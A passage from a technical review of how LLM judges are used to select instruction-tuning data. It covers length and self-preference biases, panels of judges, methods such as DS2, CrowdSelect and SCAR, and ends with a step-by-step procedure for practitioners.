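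The two results that favoured LIMA came from poor training settings. On 180 prompts, the two LIMA students trained with those settings lost 121 to 51 and 109 to 61 against a LIMA student trained with a reference setting. The Alpaca students lost to their own reference by wider margins, 136 to 35 and 145 to 30. LIMA won because the poor settings hurt its students less than they hurt Alpaca's. At the best settings they found, Moon and colleagues consider the Alpaca data arguably better, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' original result.

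The best settings for Llama-2-7B used 15 passes, and three passes gave significantly worse students. Most published students trained on 1,000 examples are therefore probably undertrained. This could matter for judge-selected data. Students may learn a uniform style within a few dozen updates, which could give a subset an early lead that disappears with more training, but none of these studies tested this.

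Moon and colleagues recommend searching for good settings for each dataset, then comparing the student models at their best settings. Judging one full set of comparisons within each dataset cost only $11.25, so most of the added cost is training. But they chose the best settings by GPT-4o's preferences, so a developer who cares about exact answers would need to repeat the search with a different test.

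### Why selection wins in some studies

AlpaGasus, Deita, and a comparison of scoring formats by Gondara and colleagues all found advantages over random selection. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

How much selection helps may depend on the quality of the pool. A judge can help just by removing Alpaca's worst responses, and a cleaner pool has fewer of these to remove. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind IFD, provides some evidence for this. With Llama-3-8B, IFD beat random selection by 5.7 points on a pool of worked reasoning that the paper describes as noisy, but by 2.9 on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and 2.2 on WizardLM. However, the pools also differ in subject and length. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would add known errors to one pool at several rates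 and measure how the gain changes.

The model being trained also seems to matter. Li and colleagues' own method selects instructions to which a model gives widely varying answers. It beat random selection by 3.7 to 6.5 points with Llama-3-8B and by 2.3 to 2.9 with Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five runs on six fixed-answer tests. Both models had already been instruction-tuned. Training Qwen on a full pool gave worse results than training it on 10,000 random examples from that pool, so selection may help here partly by limiting the damage from further training.

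These results are also evidence that selection can raise scores on exact answers, though not through a judge's ratings. SelectIT, the only method compared that relies on a rating prompt, scored below random selection in all six combinations of model and pool.

Subset size affects results, but not always in the same direction. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, the proposed method's advantage over training on the full pool peaked at 15% of the data and then declined slightly. *Chasing Random* found no size at which every method did well.

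Researchers have tested another explanation, coverage, more directly. A filter that keeps only the highest scorers may take many examples of a few kinds, while a random subset resembles the pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, grouped each pool into clusters and compared the share of examples in each cluster before and after selection. If $P$ is the distribution over clusters in the pool, $Q$ the distribution in the subset, and $M$ their average, the divergence is

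$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}.$$

The score is zero when each cluster's share of the subset matches its share of the pool. If the pool is split evenly between two clusters and the subset comes entirely from one of them, the score is about 0.22.

On three multiple-choice tasks, random subsets always had the lowest divergence, and none of five difficulty scores reliably beat random selection. Divergence correlated with accuracy at −0.71 to −0.90. Subset size may explain part of this correlation, because very small subsets tend to have both poor coverage and low accuracy. Pandia and colleagues therefore also selected for coverage directly, taking one example from each cluster. This method roughly matched random selection on the three tasks, where a random subset already covers the data well. On the varied TÜLU 3 pool, it beat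 every other method when the subset was small.

Xia and colleagues ran a similar test by selecting the highest-scoring examples within each cluster. With cross-entropy scores, this raised the average by 4.9 points for Llama-3 and 3.2 for Qwen2. It barely changed the results for SelectIT, so poor coverage was not SelectIT's main problem.

Selection has a clearer advantage when the developer knows what the student will be used for. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) selected data for school maths and for coding, and beat random selection by 4.92 points on average. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), the gain was small when the target examples came from the same source as the pool, because a random subset then already resembles the target. AlpaGasus and Deita have no such target and select generally good examples, so their results depend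 on which test is used to measure "good".

### How selection papers evaluate in 2026

Recent papers still differ on that test.

| Paper | Evaluation judge in pairwise tests | Fixed-answer tests | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* | GPT-4.1-mini | yes | medical data only |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B | no | yes |
| Li and colleagues | none | yes | yes |
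| Pandia and colleagues | none | yes | yes |

In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026) selected 5% to 15% of Alpaca or its GPT-4 version and tested the models trained on those subsets on 298 open-ended prompts. Their method matched or beat both random selection and *Superfiltering* in 19 of 24 conditions. The judges are recent, but they apply the same criteria as AlpaGasus's 2023 evaluation, including the level of detail. In the human study, models trained on the selected data beat models trained on the full pools 44 to 37 and 49 to 43. Each comparison used 100 prompts, so both leads could be due to chance.

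*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* uses both kinds of test, and their results conflict on WizardLM. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when each method selects a tenth of the pool.

| Training data | Winning score against full pool | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1.00 | 14.75 | 55.42 | 61.32 |
| IFD | 1.19 | 12.82 | 50.64 | 63.65 |
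| Deita | 1.11 | 11.42 | 51.83 | 63.52 |
| SelectIT | 1.18 | 11.43 | 51.03 | 64.11 |
| The paper's method | 1.17 | 13.13 | 52.84 | 64.90 |

GPT-4.1-mini preferred all four students trained on selected data to the student trained on the full pool. They also did better on MMLU, but scored 2.6 to 4.8 points lower on maths and had lower length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. For IFD and the paper's own method, the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate was slightly higher than the full pool's. This suggests their answers were longer, and length probably contributed to GPT-4.1-mini's preferences too.

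There is no random baseline for WizardLM, but the medical experiment has one. On medical questions from MMLU, a student trained on a random 30% of the data scored 45.67%, and one trained on everything scored 71.33%. A loss of nearly 26 points seems too large to come from less data alone, and a failed run or badly formatted answers could also explain it. Repeating the random draw would help settle this. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows better practice. It repeats its search three times with one model and reports the median. Its worst run scored 41.69, above the strongest competing method's 40.54.

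A model can also score higher on tests with fixed answers by learning the answer format rather than gaining ability. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026), training Qwen3.5-4B on a few random examples raised accuracy by 6.95 points on answer formats the model had seen in training but lowered it by 2.90 points on a format the model hadn't seen. A fair test therefore includes at least one answer format absent from the training data.

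### Reading a gain and a loss together

The results below are invented to show the missing comparisons for a case like WizardLM. A judge selects 5,000 examples from a pool of 100,000. The matched student is trained on random examples with the same response lengths and mix of tasks as the judge's selection. Strict marking counts a maths answer as correct only if it is in the requested format, while lenient marking allows any format.

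| Student | Winning score against random | Average answer (tokens) | Maths, strict (%) | Maths, lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 210 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Judge-selected | 1.24 | 330 | 42.0 | 47.0 |
| Matched random | 1.18 | 325 | 43.5 | 49.5 |
| Full pool | 1.04 | 215 | 52.0 | 53.5 |

Suppose each maths score is the average of five runs, and the runs have a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between two students then has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the winning scores come from 500 prompts, each has a margin of error of up to about 0.09.

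The judge-selected student's winning score is 0.24 above parity, but the matched student, whose data was selected without a judge, scores 0.18 above parity. Most of the gain therefore comes from longer answers or a different mix of tasks. The remaining 0.06 could be due to chance.

Under strict marking, the judge-selected student loses 6 points on maths. Lenient marking halves the loss, so about 3 points come from failing to follow the format and the other 3 from wrong answers. Length and task mix explain little of the loss from wrong answers, because the matched student loses only half a point under lenient marking. The 2.5-point gap between the two students is larger than the margin of error, so something else about the judge's choices made the judge-selected student worse at maths. The developer should look for wrong solutions among the selected maths examples and correct ones among those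 the judge rejected.

A developer building a writing assistant might still prefer the selected data if people also liked the longer answers. For a maths tutor, the full pool is the best choice in the table, although the judge rates the model trained on it well below the one trained on the selected data.

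## Reducing the preferences a judge imports

A developer can limit a judge's influence before scoring by removing the examples that don't need a judge. After scoring, the developer can correct the scores, control the style of the selected examples, or rewrite the rejected ones.

### Checking answers without a judge

A program that runs code or compares numbers gives the same result whether or not an answer sounds confident. *TACO* (2026) put such a check before the judge. Its training examples show a model solving problems about images with Python code. The researchers re-ran every code block and discarded examples whose code crashed or produced output different from what was recorded. They also dropped problems that a small model could already solve without tools. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then scored the reasoning in the remaining examples, so its preferences could affect only the choice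 among examples with working code.

Many other tasks allow similar checks. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used 93,244 reinforcement-learning tasks from NVIDIA's Nemotron family of open models and graded every answer by rule. A symbolic checker compared mathematical answers, programs had to pass up to 50 tests, and structured data had to match a given schema. The paper used these checks for rewards and evaluation, but a developer could also use them to filter training data.

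Rule-based checking also introduces a format preference. An answer that the checker couldn't grade scored 0, so a correct solution in an unexpected layout would count as wrong. A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning, and no program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. If a trusted reference answer exists but no program can compare a response with it, a judge can, as in Han and colleagues' solar-cell test.

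### Whether several judges cancel each other's preferences

For the remaining examples, a developer could average the scores of several judges. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. They were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did little or no better than its best member.

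Other results are more encouraging about using several judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had judges rate sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell steadily as panels grew from one judge to five, and adding the second judge reduced it most. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulated two weak judges, one favouring the first answer and the other the last. Together they gave better estimates than a strong, unbiased judge, because their biases cancelled.

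Family preferences might cancel in the same way, since Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four families they tested favoured their own family. Length preferences are less likely to cancel, because they mostly point the same way. The five judges in Soumik's padding test averaged +0.18. A panel of all five would be better than the worst judge, but GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 alone would be better than the panel.

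Averaging judges' scores can even increase the effect of a preference they share. The earlier judge's score is quality plus 0.3 times length plus random error. Averaging many such judges removes the random error but leaves the 0.3 weight on length. If the developer then keeps the top 10%, average quality rises by 1.68 standard deviations instead of 1.52, but average length also rises by 0.50 instead of 0.45.

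Choosing a stronger judge may help more than adding judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for a very small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's much more accurate models. In the same study, using judges from different model families did not make their errors independent when they shared a prompt.

### CrowdSelect

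In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used many models to choose instructions as well as responses. They started with 100,000 instructions and answers to each from 19 models. Reward models had already scored the answers. They computed three measures for each instruction. Difficulty is high when the average score is low, separability is the variance of the scores, and stability is how closely the scores follow model size within each model family. An instruction with scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2 is as difficult as one with scores of 6, 6, 5 and 5, but the first has a variance of 9.25 and the second 0.25.

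CrowdSelect puts the measures on a common scale and takes their weighted sum. It groups the instructions into ten clusters and selects 1,000, taking the same number of top instructions from each cluster. It pairs each instruction with its highest-scoring answer. On Arena-Hard, with DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluation judge, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 85.5 after training on this selection and 74.8 after training on a random one. But random selection reached 80.9 when it drew equally from ten clusters, and 83.2 with 30, so most of the gain may come from covering the pool evenly. The basic random baseline also paired each instruction with a random answer instead of the highest-scoring one, which makes the comparison less fair.

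Using all 19 models' answers beat using only Llama-3.1-405B's in 11 of 12 comparisons. That supports using several generators, but doesn't show that the reward models' preferences cancel out. If the reward models all favour length, the best-scoring of 19 answers will tend to be long, and instructions whose answers vary widely in length will look more separable. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward-model bias, but their main results also come from a judge, which could share the same bias.

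### Correcting inconsistent scores: DS2

A judge often gives similar examples different scores for no good reason. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced DS2, a method that uses this inconsistency to estimate how often a judge is wrong, without human scores.

The judge first rates each example's rarity, complexity and informativeness, and gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which DS2 compresses to a scale from 0 to 5. Correctness is not among the three criteria. DS2 then represents each example as a vector, finds its two nearest neighbours, and assumes that all three deserve the same score. From how often the judge's scores agree within these trios, it estimates a score transition matrix $T$, with entries

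$$T_{ij} = P(\text{judge gives } j \mid \text{true score is } i).$$

A version with only two scores, poor and good, shows how this works. Let $p$ be the true share of good examples, $a$ the probability that the judge calls a good example good, and $b$ the probability that it calls a poor one good. Suppose it calls 45% of single examples good, both examples good in 32.5% of neighbouring pairs, and all three good in 25.65% of trios. Then

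$$pa+(1-p)b=0.45,\quad pa^2+(1-p)b^2=0.325,\quad pa^3+(1-p)b^3=0.2565.$$

If the judge is better than chance, the only solution is $p=0.5$, $a=0.8$ and $b=0.1$, so

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row and column stand for poor, the second for good. In a pool of 1,000, the judge rates 450 examples good, of which 50 should be poor, and 550 poor, of which 100 should be good. DS2 flags roughly 50 examples in the first group and 100 in the second, starting with those whose scores agree least with their neighbours' scores, and replaces their scores with ones based on those neighbours. It limits these changes because the many 3s in a real pool would otherwise lower the rare 5s.

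Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but calls every long answer good. Half the pool is truly good, a quarter is poor and short, and a quarter is poor and long. If long answers are neighbours of other long answers, every trio agrees, and all three percentages are 75%. The true matrix and DS2's estimate are then

$$T_{\text{true}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{estimated}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

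DS2 would estimate that the judge makes no errors, so it would not correct any scores. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the example's true score, but errors caused by a style preference depend on the example's style.

In practice, neighbouring examples often share a topic but not a style, so DS2 may catch some of the bias. One example answered a question about the colour of Mars with "Rusty Red" and scored 2, while a neighbouring answer in a full sentence scored 5. But a wrong answer can also be close to a right one and be given the same score. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that changing a single word can reverse a text's meaning without changing its embedding much.

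Finally, DS2 sorts the pool by corrected score and, within each score, puts the examples farthest from their neighbours first. The table gives the average over five tests, most of which have fixed answers, for Llama-3.1-8B trained on 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000.

| Rating model | Scores only | Scores and diversity | Corrected scores and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
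| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Random selection averaged 57.4 and the full pool 57.7. Diversity added 1.1 to 2.1 points, and correction added 0.4 to 1.2. With GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of the gain from correction came from 11 more correct answers on a 200-question maths test, a difference that could be due to chance. With Mistral-7B as the student, correction added 0 to 1.1 points. With the older LLaMA-2-7B, no version of DS2 beat the full pool.

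Pang and colleagues also tried pooling the examples that the three rating models had scored highest. This averaged 58.2, no better than using one model's scores alone.

The corrected selections still favoured the source with the longest answers. Between 60% and 70% of the selected examples came from WizardLM, which made up a third of the pool. WizardLM's responses average about 350 tokens, while the averages for the other four sources range from 28 to 189. Some of this preference may be deserved, since the judge was rating complexity and informativeness.

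### Adjusting for length

A developer who has run the padding test can subtract the measured effect of padding from each score. A stricter adjustment removes all association between score and length, either by regression or by selecting the same share of examples from each narrow length band. The table shows the results of both adjustments for the judge from the earlier model when the top 10% of examples are kept. The figures are rises, measured in standard deviations, first with length and quality unrelated and then with a correlation of 0.5 between them.

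| Ranking by | Length (unrelated) | Quality (unrelated) | Length (correlated) | Quality (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.45 | 1.52 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| Score minus padding effect | 0.00 | 1.57 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| Score minus all association with length | 0.00 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 1.32 |

Subtracting the padding effect removes the judge's preference for padding with almost no downside. Length bands also keep the student's answers from growing longer, but they reduce quality somewhat if longer answers really are better.

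Experiments with other kinds of score gave similar results. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) selects examples whose internal activations resemble those of target examples. Summing activations across tokens favoured examples about as long as the targets, while averaging them removed this bias and widened the range of lengths. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), however, adjusting the score for length did not improve the selected data. The researchers suggest that the adjustment let in short responses from which a model could learn little.

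Another option is to correct the scorer during training. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balanced its reward models' training data by length and added a penalty for rewarding longer answers. Deita's quality scorer could similarly be retrained on padded rewrites that are scored no higher than the originals.

### Choosing one style on purpose: SCAR

In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) instead selected for style deliberately, arguing that a student model learns better from answers in a consistent style. To test this, they paired the same kinds of instructions with answers from different sources. GPT-3.5 produced one set by rewriting the human answers while keeping their content, and another by answering from scratch. Llama-2-13B also answered from scratch. GPT-4 rated a sample of each set for correctness. The student models were Llama-3-8B for chat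 and CodeLlama-7B for code.

| Source of answers | Chat, correctness rating | Chat, win rate (%) | Code, correctness rating | Code, solved at first try (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.14 | 1.93 | 3.70 | 26.56 |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting people | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.70 | 29.82 |
| GPT-3.5, from scratch | 4.16 | 5.67 | 3.45 | 31.00 |
| Llama-2-13B, from scratch | 3.48 | 6.22 | 1.70 | 26.42 |

The code results support the argument, because training on GPT-3.5's answers produced a better student than training on human answers, even though GPT-4 rated the two sets about equally correct. The results also show the argument's limit, since training on Llama-2-13B's code, which was consistent but often wrong, brought no improvement. In chat, the least correct answers produced the highest win rate. The evaluation judge was Llama-3-70B, so a preference for its own model family may have contributed, and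 correcting for length would not have removed that effect.

SCAR trains a small model to score GPT-3.5's own answers above its rewrites of human answers, and those rewrites above the human originals. It trains on a pair only if both answers pass a quality threshold. When weak Llama-2-13B answers replaced GPT-3.5's in training, the scorer chose consistent but wrong or unhelpful examples without the threshold.

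Li and colleagues then used SCAR to select from a mixture of 320,000 examples. OLMo-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 5.64% after training on 5,000 of them, compared with 3.86% for the official version trained on the full set. On coding tests, StarCoder-15.5B scored 40.14 after training on 2,500 examples and 37.85 after training on all 13,000. Neither comparison included a random baseline. In the main experiments, SCAR usually beat random selection, but choosing the longest answers did about as well as SCAR on open-ended synthetic data. When one model had written the whole pool, SCAR's advantage was only about 1 to 3 points.

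SCAR deliberately favours answers that sound like one model, as a judge with self-preference does by accident. A uniform style may help the student learn, but selecting for it discards correct answers that people wrote in their own way. This conflict is worst when a single score covers both correctness and style. A developer can avoid much of it by filtering for correctness first and then, where an instruction has several correct answers, keeping the one closest to a chosen style. The second step loses no instructions, and the style can be terse if that's what users want.

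### Rewriting low-scored examples

Rewriting rejected examples avoids losing their content. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 123,786 examples that had scored 0 to 2 after DS2's correction. They grouped similar examples, chose representatives, and had GPT-4o-mini combine them into new instruction-response pairs. GPT-4o-mini then checked each pair for missing information, unclear questions and irrelevant answers, and revised it up to twice under fixed repair rules. This produced 54,888 examples.

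| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scored examples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Longest low-scored examples | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| Each example rewritten separately | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Combined without checks and repairs | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Full reconstruction | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| High-scored examples | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full pool | 48.7 | 56.8 |

These are averages over the same five tests used for DS2. Rewriting alone added less than a point, so the gain depended on the checks and repairs. With Llama, training on the longest "low-quality" examples worked better than training on the whole high-scored set, which is a reason to doubt the scores.

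Yang and colleagues checked 30 of the rewritten examples by hand. They found 28 clear questions but only 18 faithful and consistent answers, and only 14 examples passed all five criteria.

GPT-4o-mini rated the original examples, rewrote them and checked the results, so its style could enter the data at every stage, and the tests would not have revealed this. Rewriting can also impose a style on every example, while a filter can only choose among the styles already in the pool. Zhao and colleagues nearly doubled a student's AlpacaEval win rate by having ChatGPT rewrite its training responses. A developer should therefore have a different model check the rewrites and compare their facts with those in the originals.

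### What open recipes do

Developers of open models describe much larger training sets than the selection papers do. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the institute's TÜLU 3 recipe of choosing the best existing datasets and adding synthetic data. One mix has 939,104 prompts and another has 866,138. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used more than 18 million samples. NVIDIA removed malformed examples, repetitive reasoning, and answers with certain political phrases. It set the amount of each dataset by how much data a model needed to do well on that dataset's task alone. These rules are easy to inspect and leave little room for a judge's preferences, although the data keeps the styles of the models that generated it.

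*Olmo 3* (2025) replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. That probably improved many answers, but it also gave them one model's style.

Some recipes still use judges. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 translated pretraining documents into twelve Indian languages and scored its own translations from 0 to 100. It rewrote translations that scored below 75 and kept the rewrites only if they passed. NVIDIA warns that Gemma may favour its own translations. *FineInstructions* relies on one small judge, but its rubric reserves the top score for answers without "extraneous, vague, or repetitive content". That wording should discourage padding, though confirming this would require testing the judge on padded answers.

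### A procedure for a practitioner

1. Run programs on everything they can check, and use trusted reference answers where they exist. Han and colleagues' judge was far more reliable with the correct answer than without it.
2. Remove near-duplicates and fix the share of each type of task before scoring. In CrowdSelect's tests, drawing evenly from clusters gave much of the gain on its own.
3. Test candidate judges on padded, hedged and differently authored versions of the same answers, and pick the least biased. Adding more judges helps less, because their errors overlap.
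4. Score on a 1–5 or 0–100 scale, as Gondara and colleagues recommend, and subtract the measured effect of padding. DS2 can then correct inconsistent scores, but not a preference that neighbouring examples share.
5. Choose a style openly, and only among answers that have passed the check for correctness. Llama-2-13B's consistent but faulty code did not help SCAR's student.
6. Rewrite rejected examples only if someone can check a sample against the originals. In Yang and colleagues' sample, fewer than half passed.
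7. Compare the student with several random baselines, including one matched on length and task, using tests with fixed answers. Xia and colleagues found few reliable gains over random selection in large pools.
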